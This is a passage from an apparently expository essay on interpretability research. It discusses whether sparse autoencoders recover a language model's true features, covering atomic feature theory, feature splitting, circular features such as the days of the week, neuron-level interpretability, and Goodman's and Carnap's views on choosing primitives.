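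The first half of this example follows from counting dimensions. Inputs that combine ten given atoms fill a ten-dimensional space. Nine directions span only nine dimensions, and finitely many nine-dimensional spaces cannot cover a ten-dimensional one, just as finitely many lines cannot cover a plane. For the second half, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the rival directions needed to rebuild it. They show that if the rival set always uses fewer than 2K directions at a time, each atom can be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival set has at least as many directions as there are atoms. They also checked their theorems in the proof language Lean.

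For almost every choice of atomic directions, the penalty for a smaller dictionary is much more severe:

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

Here d is the number of dimensions, and m must be larger than d. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, leaving out a tenth of the directions would require more than 300 active directions on some inputs.

In the example of the blue square, the dictionary of combinations needed only one active latent instead of two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the example is not rich. Blue and square always had the same strength, so one direction could stand for both. If their strengths vary independently, a single direction for blue squares cannot reproduce every mixture. Whether "blue square" can replace its parts therefore depends on how the strengths vary in the network, which researchers can investigate.

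Richness is still a demanding assumption, because it requires inputs for every set of K atoms, even impossible combinations such as a circle that is also a square. Garfinkle and Hillar's result suggests that lacking inputs for these combinations may do little harm, but it does not cover rivals of every size. No finite collection of texts is rich when K is 2 or more, since finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines. Richness is therefore an idealisation of having very many varied texts.

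More importantly, the theorem does not show that any network satisfies the postulate. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the linear representation hypothesis. There is also more than one way to define an atom. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a modified inner product, which changes how similarity between directions is measured, and gives its own proof that sparse descriptions in terms of atoms are unique. Each proof gives a definite answer only if its assumptions hold for the network.

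### Why a small dictionary could find real atoms

A language model probably has far more atoms than an SAE has latents. Peng and colleagues prove that even a small SAE should find the most common atoms, rather than the mixtures it learns when hedging, and that wider SAEs should keep these atoms and add rarer ones. They call this the recovery principle.

They illustrate it with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree in a field, which would take "sidewalktree" plus a second word that cancels the sidewalk. Separate words for trees and sidewalks are more useful, and remain useful as the vocabulary grows.

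To state the principle, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or on the total number of atoms. An atom is thus safe if it is common enough compared with everything the dictionary has to leave out.

This guarantee can be weak. If the frequency of the j-th most common atom is proportional to 1/j², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers about √(m/C) atoms. Even if C were 1, a dictionary of 10,000 latents would be guaranteed to contain only about 100 atoms. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs did much better than this guarantee in simulations with up to 4,096 known atoms, with eight active at a time.

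The theorem also has conditions that are hard to check in a real network. The SAE must allow the right number of active latents, K. Each atom must sometimes occur without each of the others, because the data cannot distinguish two atoms that always occur together. The SAE's error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the simple encoder of an ordinary SAE is not expressive enough to find the solutions covered by the standard uniqueness theorems, so an ordinary SAE may not meet this last condition.

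### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which a search engine can compare with the vectors of other texts. They trained TopK SAEs on the embeddings of about 90 million texts. The SAEs ranged in width from 512 to 131,072, doubling at each step, and the number of active latents rose with width, from 32 to 64 to 128.

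The first prediction was that many latents in a small SAE would have a match in every larger one. At width 4,096, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

They then retrained some of the smaller SAEs with 128 active latents, the number used in the two largest. These are the shares of directions that persisted in all larger SAEs:

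| Width | Gemini, original | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, original | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

The figure of about 70% therefore depends partly on giving smaller SAEs fewer active latents. This fits poorly with the theory, which assumes the same K at every width. A possible explanation is that a small dictionary has latents for only some of the atoms in each text, so it cannot use 128 active latents well. The number of active latents also mattered in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where about 64% of latents recurred across random seeds when 64 could be active, but almost none did when 256 could.

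The theory is consistent with the roughly 30% of directions that did not persist, because an SAE that is too small may contain mixtures as well as atoms. But it does not predict how many directions should persist, because the constant C is unknown and the guaranteed set of persistent latents might be large or very small. No particular percentage would therefore have counted as failure.

Peng and colleagues also compared how common the latents were at each width. The wider SAEs had about as many common latents as the narrower ones, along with many more rare ones. This shows that wider SAEs do more than divide features more finely, since that alone should have made common latents scarce. By contrast, K-means, a method that puts each text in exactly one group, produced smaller groups as the number of groups grew. The comparison with K-means is not entirely fair, because an SAE can describe a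 text with up to 128 latents.

The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts would share the atoms common in both texts. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched between any two of these SAEs. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, at most 15% matched, and the share was usually close to zero.

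Some of the collections overlapped, which would raise the higher figures. Principal component analysis is also easy to beat, because it forces its directions to be perpendicular and so could not recover atoms that aren't, even if they existed. K-means group directions would have been a harder comparison. If they matched equally well across collections, the agreement might reflect topics the collections share rather than atoms.

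To test the third prediction, the researchers used three hierarchies with known labels: the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of living things. For each category, they chose the latent that best detected it on half of the examples and measured that latent's F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at an SAE width of 65,536 or 131,072, so the largest SAEs had good latents for both parent and child categories.

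But the labels describe the world, and the network's own features need not match them. When the researchers embedded only the names of cities, no SAE of any width reliably detected the continent, so they had to embed the question of which continent the city is in. Evidently, a feature for Europe was not active every time the text named a European city, so this model's features do not strictly follow the geographical hierarchy.

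### Why a parent vanishes and returns

Under the third prediction, wide SAEs contain both parents and children, so a parent that disappears as the dictionary grows should come back when the dictionary grows further. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale splitting because the parent is missing only at intermediate widths. They explain it with "molecules", learned directions that combine several atoms.

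Take three perpendicular atoms for pet, dog and cat. Half of the texts have pet and dog at strength 1, and the other half have pet and cat at strength 1. An SAE can spend one, two or three latents on this family:

| Latents | Directions | Active on a dog text | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 pet + dog + cat)/√6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (pet + dog)/√2 and (pet + cat)/√2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet, dog and cat | 2 | 0 |

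With one latent, the best direction is mostly pet with a little of each child. The latent is active on every text, like the pet atom, but it reconstructs a dog text as the pet direction plus half of the dog direction and half of the cat direction. With two latents, the SAE can reconstruct every text perfectly by using one molecule that combines pet with dog and another that combines pet with cat. No latent is then active on both dog and cat texts, so the parent seems to be missing, although both molecules include its direction. With three latents, the SAE can represent each atom separately, and the parent reappears.

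Two latents already give an error of zero in the example, but a third can help with real data, where strengths vary. Suppose a text has pet at strength 1 and dog at only 0.5. The pet-and-dog molecule can add the two atoms only in equal amounts, so its best reconstruction is 0.75 of each, with a squared error of 0.125. Separate latents for pet and dog reconstruct this text perfectly, but both have to be active. The parent latent, pet, therefore returns only if the SAE has room for a third latent and can use two at once.

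The SAEs for Gemini show this pattern for words beginning with "a". This table gives the share of words with each prefix that activated the best latent for "a":

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents covered most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words. Each combined its own two-letter direction with a smaller amount of the "a" direction. At width 131,072, the SAE had a general "a" latent as well as latents for the longer prefixes.

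This case also shows a weakness in the persistence figures. The "a" latent at width 2,048 still pointed almost entirely along the largest SAE's direction for "a", with a coefficient of 0.92. A comparison of directions could therefore count it as persistent, even though it no longer responded to most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". An equal mixture of two atoms can also pass the 0.7 threshold, as "blue square" did.

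The SAEs with more latents also had more active latents, so either change could have brought the parent back. Peng and colleagues separated the two by giving the smaller SAEs 128 active latents as well. The effect disappeared, and they concluded that too strict a limit on active latents may be the main cause of feature splitting. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that the wrong L0 produces the wrong features. The vanishing parent is therefore poor evidence about the effect of width, and the original prediction that parents return because the dictionary grows remains largely untested.

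The result favours treating intermediate latents as composites, because an SAE with enough active latents to represent "a" and "ab" separately did so. But allowing 128 active latents, which restored the parent, also made the small SAEs' directions less persistent overall, so no single setting did best on both measures.

Peng and colleagues apply the same explanation to the clusters that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, where latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lay close to one for the Golden Gate Bridge. On their account, these latents are molecules that share an atom for the region, and a weaker sparsity penalty should separate them. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that such neighbours are separate features. In the Gemini SAEs, the median similarity between latents for "a" prefixes fell from 0.14 at width 32,768 to 0.01 at width 131,072, as the molecular account predicts. The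 number of active latents also doubled between those widths.

The molecular model uses the latents of the largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms. It counts them as pure by definition, even though a still larger SAE might break them up. The molecules can also be complicated. One latent at width 4,096 was active on texts about mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The researchers list five main components for this latent, but the full reconstruction of its direction used 17.

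### What stays undetermined when features are nested

Nested features violate the condition that every atom must sometimes occur without each of the others, so the recovery principle does not directly cover them. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families in which the parent always occurs with exactly one of its two children. This version guarantees that a large enough SAE will have latents that are active on the right inputs, but not that the latents' directions will match the atoms' directions.

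The reason is a simple identity. Let p and c be the directions of a parent and child, with strengths zₚ and z𝒸. Add λ times the child's strength to the parent's strength, and subtract λ times the parent's direction from the child's direction:

(zₚ + λz𝒸)p + z𝒸(c − λp) = zₚp + λz𝒸p + z𝒸c − λz𝒸p = zₚp + z𝒸c

The two changes cancel, so the vector stays the same. If λ is zero or positive, the new parent strength is above zero on exactly the same inputs as before, because the child is active only when the parent is. The child's strength does not change.

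With λ = 0.5, the new dog direction is the old one minus half of the pet direction. A text that had pet and dog each at strength 1 now has pet at strength 1.5 and the new dog direction at strength 1. Both descriptions are equally sparse and accurate. The data determine which texts involve pets and which involve dogs, but not whether the dog direction is unrelated to the pet direction or points partly away from it.

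Negative values of λ bring back feature absorption. If pet and dog always have the same strength on dog texts, setting λ = −1 reduces the pet strength to zero on those texts and turns the dog direction into dog plus pet. Peng and colleagues exclude this by assuming that a child can be much stronger than its parent. With λ = −1, a text with dog at 0.9 and pet at 0.1 would get a pet strength of −0.8, which the postulate does not allow. So even the claim that activation patterns are unique depends on this assumption, which nobody has shown to hold in general.

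Experiments on the network's output may not settle the matter either. *HiPACE* (2026) changed a language model's activations along directions for parent categories, such as fruit, and for their children, such as apple, banana and pear. Both kinds of change had similar effects on the model's scores for the parent category. The effect came from the space that parent and children share, not from one special parent direction, as one would expect if several choices of direction work equally well.

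### Do different models share atoms?

If atoms reflect the structure of what texts are about, two models might represent the same atoms along different directions. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work, listed this as its fourth prediction. The later paper treats it as an additional hypothesis that each model has its own A but all models share the same z.

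Directions in different models are not comparable, so the researchers compared activations on 89 million texts that both models had embedded. Among the 131,072 latents in each of the largest SAEs, they found about 11,000 pairs (8% of each dictionary) with a correlation of at least 0.7 and about 27,000 (21%) with at least 0.5. The true numbers may be higher, because they checked only the most promising pairs. The matches include latents for mechanical bearings, entries in the Eurovision Song Contest, and milkvetch, a group of plants.

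Some matched latents respond to words as much as to concepts. The two latents for butter, whose correlation is 0.79, are both active on "West Buttercreek Airport", and the two for bearings are both active on a description of the fantasy novel *Bearing an Hourglass*. So a feature that both models share may not be the concept its label suggests. The matches are also weaker evidence for universal atoms because both models learned from human text and most latents had no match at either threshold.

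### Would a network without atoms pass the tests?

The tests support the postulate only to the extent that a network without atoms would probably have failed them. Much of the persistence could have a simpler explanation. Common kinds of text contribute most to an SAE's loss, so SAEs of every width, trained on any broad collection, might devote latents to them whether or not the network has atoms. Peng and colleagues found that persistent latents were more common than the rest. At widths of 16,384 and above, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. Both the recovery principle and the simpler explanation predict this.

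Researchers could test whether persistent latents are evidence of atoms by training SAEs on artificial vectors that form clusters, as texts on similar topics do, but contain no sparse set of underlying features. If the latents of these SAEs were equally persistent, persistence would be weak evidence for atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights is a partial control of this kind. It shows that stability depends on something the network has learned, but not whether that is a set of atoms.

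Embeddings are also a special case because they are a model's final output, which no later layer uses. Chanin and colleagues tested whether a model uses the "S" direction in its later computation, but researchers cannot run that test on the atoms of an embedding. A model that generates text computes vectors for each token at every layer and uses them in further computation. These vectors may mix information about the text so far with information about what to write next. Peng and colleagues name them as a natural next target for their tests.

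No independent replication or direct reply seems to have appeared yet. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists as an open question whether SAEs recover true features, "if such features exist", or only one of many possible decompositions.

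## What if the basic unit is not a single direction?

SAEs and the atomic theory are both based on the assumption that a network represents each basic feature along one direction, with varying strength. The day of the week fits this assumption poorly because it has seven values that repeat in a cycle. Some researchers now treat planes or curves as the basic units, and others have gone back to single neurons.

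### Seven days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to search for units larger than a single direction. They grouped latents with similar directions in an SAE for GPT-2 Small, rebuilt activation vectors from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results. In one cluster, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Two other clusters gave circles, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century.

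If the circle has a radius of 1 and Monday lies on the first axis, the days have these coordinates:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate alone cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. With both coordinates, moving forward one day is a rotation of about 51 degrees, so moving two days forward from Monday is a rotation of about 103 degrees, which ends at Wednesday.

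Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. The latitude and longitude of places might be independent, and breeds of dog might exclude one another, so neither feature would be irreducible. Real data meet these conditions only to a degree, so they scored 1,000 clusters on how irreducible each was. The cluster for days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

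The researchers also asked language models 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered 8. GPT-2 therefore has the circle but cannot do the arithmetic. In the two larger models, the researchers changed the position on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole activation vector for one from a question about the other day. So the plane contains most of the information about the day that these models need to answer.

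### The day, the circle or the coordinates?

A GPT-2 Small SAE with 768 latents has a single latent for days of the week. One with 49,152 latents has a latent for each day and some that cover several days. The direction of the smaller SAE's latent is close to the average of the larger SAE's seven single-day latents.

If the circle were centred on zero, that average would be zero, as the columns of the table show. But Engels and colleagues note that the full shape is more like a cone, which widens as the representation gets stronger, so the average points along the cone's axis. The small SAE's latent therefore indicates that a text mentions a day but not which one, and the wider SAE adds the position on the circle.

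The three candidates for the primitive have different consequences for a concept such as MONDAY:

- If each day is a separate feature, MONDAY could be primitive, and the circle would only reflect how similar the days' directions are.
- If the circle is the feature, MONDAY is one of its values, as noon is a value of the time of day. It is not built from other concepts, but the network could not have it without having the rest of the circle.
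- If the coordinates are the features, MONDAY is complex. Its parts would have no names, and turning the axes would give different parts that serve equally well.

The coordinates seem the weakest candidate, since nothing about a circle favours one pair of axes. Treating each day as a separate atom is a problem for the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues, which requires any four atoms to have linearly independent directions if two can be active at once. Seven directions on a three-dimensional cone cannot meet that requirement, though in a real network they may spread over more dimensions.

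### Why an SAE cuts a circle into pieces

A multi-dimensional feature would give an SAE a reason to split it even if the network had no separate feature for any of the pieces. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how many latents an SAE needs to reconstruct one such feature. Let d be the number of dimensions of the feature, k the number of latents that the SAE can spend on it at a time, t the length of the feature's contribution to the activation vector, and ε the largest error allowed. If k is smaller than d, the number of latents N satisfies

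N ≥ C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on the error. Dalili and Mahdavi say that the feature splits if N has to be larger than k. Once k reaches d, just d directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction, provided that activations can be negative.

For a circle, d is 2. With one active latent at a time, evenly spaced directions work best, and the worst errors occur halfway between neighbours. Keeping every error below 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and below 1% takes 315. With two active at a time, three directions 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly, even if activations cannot be negative. In higher dimensions, the number of latents needed grows faster as the allowed error shrinks. For a six-dimensional feature and two active latents, the bound quadruples each time the allowed error halves.

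The theorem assumes that the feature takes a continuous range of values. If the days of the week were exactly seven points, seven latents with one active at a time would reconstruct them perfectly, and splitting could stop there. Also, k counts only the latents active for one feature, while the SAE's L0 counts all active latents. An SAE with an L0 of 64 could easily use three latents for the day of the week, unless they were needed for other features in the text. When Dalili and Mahdavi halved L0 from 64 to 32 in a test with artificial features, the number of latents that mainly accounted for a 16-dimensional feature rose from 32 to 647, while the number for a four-dimensional feature stayed near 8.

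An L1 penalty encourages splitting even when the number of latents is unlimited. If two perpendicular latents already span the plane, adding a third pointing diagonally between them lowers the penalty on inputs near the diagonal, just as merging mathematics with algebra did. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a feature spread evenly around the circle and a penalty that is not too strong, adding any new direction within the plane lowers the best average loss an SAE can achieve. The result does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

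Feature splitting therefore has a third possible interpretation. The fine latents may be pieces of one feature that no single direction can represent, rather than the network's real features or composites of a general feature and a specific one.

### Letting latents work in groups

If one direction per latent is the problem, an SAE could instead learn groups of directions. Dalili and Mahdavi's version, SASA, keeps the groups with the strongest total activity for each input and uses every direction in them. A penalty removes unneeded dimensions from each group.

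For GPT-2, they trained 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time. They compared these with three kinds of ordinary SAE that had the same total number of directions. Some tests used ten families of concepts, such as days, months and colours.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
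| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of predictions from a written description | 88.4% | 83.2% |
| Language model's performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |

SASA's advantage on absorption in concept families comes partly from the scoring, which credited SASA for a whole group but the methods it was compared with for only a single latent. Two other comparisons are fairer, because the first-letter test scored individual coordinates for every method and the member-identification test allowed each method six directions. SASA did worse with written descriptions, which is understandable because one description has to cover everything a group does.

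The groups also affect what a language model writes. In Mistral 7B, one group contained the complete ring of months. Where a month's name was likely, removing the directions of a group for months lowered its probability from 86% to 41%. This shows that the model uses something in that region, but removing separate latents for months might have the same effect.

Using groups of directions still leaves the analyst with a choice like that of width, because the analyst sets both the number of groups and their size. Reducing the group size from six directions to two raised absorption in concept families from 23.9% to 43.4%. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of a six-dimensional space. The group could be one feature for time, or four features that shared a group because six dimensions had room for them.

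Thomas Fel and colleagues developed a similar method, the block-sparse featurizer, in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). It assumes that an activation vector is a sum of contributions from a few low-dimensional regions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the model as

activation vector = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + noise

This looks like the sum that SAEs use, but each D is a small set of perpendicular directions and each z is a list of coordinates instead of one strength. On each input, the method keeps the k lists with the largest norms and sets the rest, which are most of them, to zero, so a whole circle of colours could become active as a single unit.

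### Curves in the activation vectors

The days form a circle, and other concepts form other curves or surfaces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call these shapes manifolds, though they admit the word is partly convention and partly hope. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B they found curves for ages, temperatures and years, and a curved surface on which colours vary in hue and lightness. Moving an activation vector gradually from the centre of one value to the centre of another changed the model's predictions smoothly.

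An SAE can represent such a shape in several ways. It captures the shape if a small fixed set of latents spans the space it lies in and is active for every point. It shatters the shape if each latent covers a different stretch and few are active together. Bhalla and colleagues call a third outcome dilution, in which the latents overlap but the SAE uses more of them than the shape has dimensions.

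They first trained SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Capture was best with about four active latents. Fewer led to shattering, and more led to dilution. They then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, with 64, 128 or 256 active latents, and found dilution. The SAEs needed many more latents to reconstruct each shape than its dimensions required.

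Each latent for days covered its own region of the space, but the boundaries depended on the type of SAE. TopK divided the space by angle, while the L1 penalty produced straighter boundaries. Many of the latents for years responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. This looks more like combining two features than cutting a curve into stretches. The network might represent 1987 with one feature for the 1980s and another for years ending in 7, in which case the curve would not be a basic unit.

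Bhalla and colleagues propose that their account explains why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree. A circle can be divided at many points, and no division is more correct than another. This is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents from different runs lie largely in the same region.

Finding the groups afterwards is difficult. Bhalla and colleagues tested which measures of similarity put latents for the same shape together, using the shapes for days, colours and temperatures. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, worked poorly. Patterns of joint activity, meaning whether latents tend to be active together or to exclude one another, worked better. The test was small, with only three latents for each of the three shapes. The method also found a shape that nobody had been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific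 measurement is.

### Could separate features form the same curve?

A defender of single directions can reply that the curve is just how a set of correlated one-dimensional features looks when plotted. Suppose a network has seven separate features for the days of the week and gives neighbouring days more similar directions, because texts use them in similar ways. A plot of the seven would show a ring. Engels and colleagues grant that any multi-dimensional feature can be rewritten as a sum of one-dimensional ones, but their hypothesis adds that the units should be independent of one another, and the seven day-features are not.

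Their best evidence for a real circle comes from the positions between days. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" a little towards Tuesday. But adding a small amount of a neighbouring day's feature to Monday's would produce the same shifts. An equal mixture of two neighbouring days would lie on the straight line between them, at 90% of the circle's radius, while the halfway point on a true circle would be at 100%. This difference would be hard to see in noisy data.

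Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's representation to points across the plane, including some far inside and outside the circle, and concluded that the model reads the day from the angle. Seven separate day detectors, with the strongest one deciding, would produce much the same pattern, since they would divide the plane into seven wedges. A better test would look at what the later layers do. If they rotate the representation by an angle that depends on the number of days to add, the model is using the circle to compute, which seven separate features would not explain. If they look up the answer for each pair of day and number, the days are separate units. Engels and colleagues describe earlier work that found circle-based algorithms in small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic.

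### Why neurons are special

Neurons are part of the network, whereas an SAE's directions and groups come from an analyst's training objective. Neurons also have a special role in the network's computation, because a layer applies its nonlinear function to each one separately.

A layer of two neurons that replaces negative values with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (1.41, 0). Replacing negative values with zero then changes nothing, and turning the axes back gives (1, −1). Applying the same rule along the turned axes is therefore a different computation. In the parts of a network that only add vectors and take weighted sums, any set of axes works equally well, because adjusting the weights can compensate for turning the axes.

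A neuron also resembles a latent because it has a rule for when it is active and a direction that it adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the running total that passes between layers. Analysts don't have to choose how many neurons there are.

Researchers at Anthropic accepted in 2023 that the neuron was the most natural unit of computation, but they turned to SAEs because many neurons responded to unrelated inputs. Being a natural unit of computation does not guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning.

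### Are the neurons already clean?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons do have a single meaning, and that researchers had misread the classic examples of mixed neurons. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's new explanation is that it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

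Whether such a neuron has one job or two depends partly on our vocabulary. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the set of inputs that activate a neuron as a concept, whether or not we have a word for it. Every neuron then has a single concept by definition, so the definition cannot show that the inputs share anything besides activating the neuron. Cammarata's claim is stronger and easier to test, because if it is right, other V shapes should activate the neuron too.

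Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its design but the same size and data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had one neuron for cars in general, and large ones had neurons for many kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting, except that these are different networks, which may really have different features, whereas SAEs of different widths can describe the same network.

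Neurons in language models such as Qwen3-32B can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how one counts weak activations and on what one considers a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He calls his essay an informal working hypothesis.

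His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others made more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). In another Qwen model, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised subnetworks to zero on each input, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easier. The researchers accept that some neurons have mixed roles.

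inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement of sparsity on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. An explanation in terms of neurons may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe. SAEs do not necessarily do better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons gave as sparse a description as SAE latents when they traced how a model produces an output.

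### Counting by input or by output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

One of their examples, from Llama 3.1 8B, is a neuron that helps the model produce "John" in the names of both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a Gospel writer. Its output has a single function, though someone who looked only at its inputs might call it mixed because they have little in common. The 1% figure is based on outputs, so it does not show that 99% of neurons respond to a single kind of input. It is also doubtful that the neuron represents a concept of one person rather than a word the model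 can use for several.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. So even if each neuron has a clear function, a concept such as EINSTEIN may have no neuron of its own. Many neurons might each contribute part of the concept, much as the Einstein latent broke down into science, fame and Germany. Or the whole pattern across neurons might represent Einstein, without any single neuron representing part of the concept.

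Critics doubt that clearer neurons do much to improve our understanding of AI models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neurons could still be the right units even if researchers can explain only that much so far.

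### Is this the dispute over width again?

Narrower SAEs leave out some information, which partly explains disagreements about width, but disagreements about the kind of unit can remain even when nothing is left out. For example, a set of seven latents, one for each day of the week, and a single circle can both describe the same seven points perfectly. Reconstruction error therefore cannot decide between them, and we have to look at how later layers use the days.

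The two disputes overlap because most of the alternatives have their own version of the width problem. Researchers still have to decide how large a group of directions may be, or how different two of a neuron's responses must be to count as separate functions. Using neurons as the basic unit removes only the choice of how many units there are.

Different units may also be right for different purposes. A layer could represent the days of the week on a circle while each of its neurons responded to one part of that circle, as SAE latents do. The network would then compute with the neurons, but the unit it represents would be the whole circle. SAEs are used to find one list of units that serves both purposes, but Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations.

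## Is there a fact about which set of primitives is the real one?

Two sets of basic units can describe the same thing equally well. For example, the days of the week can be described as seven separate units or as points on one circle. Philosophers met this problem long before SAEs existed, when choosing the basic terms of a language or a theory.

### Two languages with the same power

Suppose one language has two primitives, P for "large" and Q for "red", along with the logical words "and", "or" and "not". A second language has P and R, where R applies to anything that is exactly one of large and red. A large blue ball is R, and so is a small red one, but a large red ball is not. English speakers have to define R using P and Q. Speakers of the second language have to define Q, and they can do so by saying that something is Q if it is exactly one of P and R:

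| P | Q | R: exactly one of P and Q | Exactly one of P and R |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true |
| true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | false |

The last column matches the column for Q, so the definition works. The two sets of primitives are interdefinable: each can define every member of the other, so they have the same expressive power. The second language is not much clumsier, since "large and red" becomes "P and not R" and "large or red" becomes "P or R".

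We therefore can't determine which primitives a mind has from its expressive power, yet Fodor's argument depends on which ones it has. Someone who starts with P and Q can build R, and someone who starts with P and R can build Q. By Fodor's argument, the first person can't learn Q and the second can, although both can think about exactly the same things.

### Goodman on choosing a starting point

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman studied systems that define everything else from a few primitives. In *Extralogical Bases*, Goodman (1977) uses the term "extralogical basis" for all of a system's primitives except its basic logical terms. In his view, nothing obliges us to choose one basis over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) gives the example of points in geometry, which can be defined as certain sets of lines or of nested spheres. A set of lines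 is not a set of spheres, but either definition will do if it gives the right relations between points.

Rudolf Carnap, whose work Goodman was continuing, took whole moments of experience as primitive and tried to extract qualities such as colours from them. Goodman instead built moments of experience out of qualities. He wrote that Carnap's primitives "simply constitute one possible starting point". Cohnitz argues in *The Unity of Goodman's Thought* that the two agreed on this point, although many readers have taken Goodman to be correcting Carnap. If Carnap and Goodman are right, whether RED is primitive depends on which system is being used.

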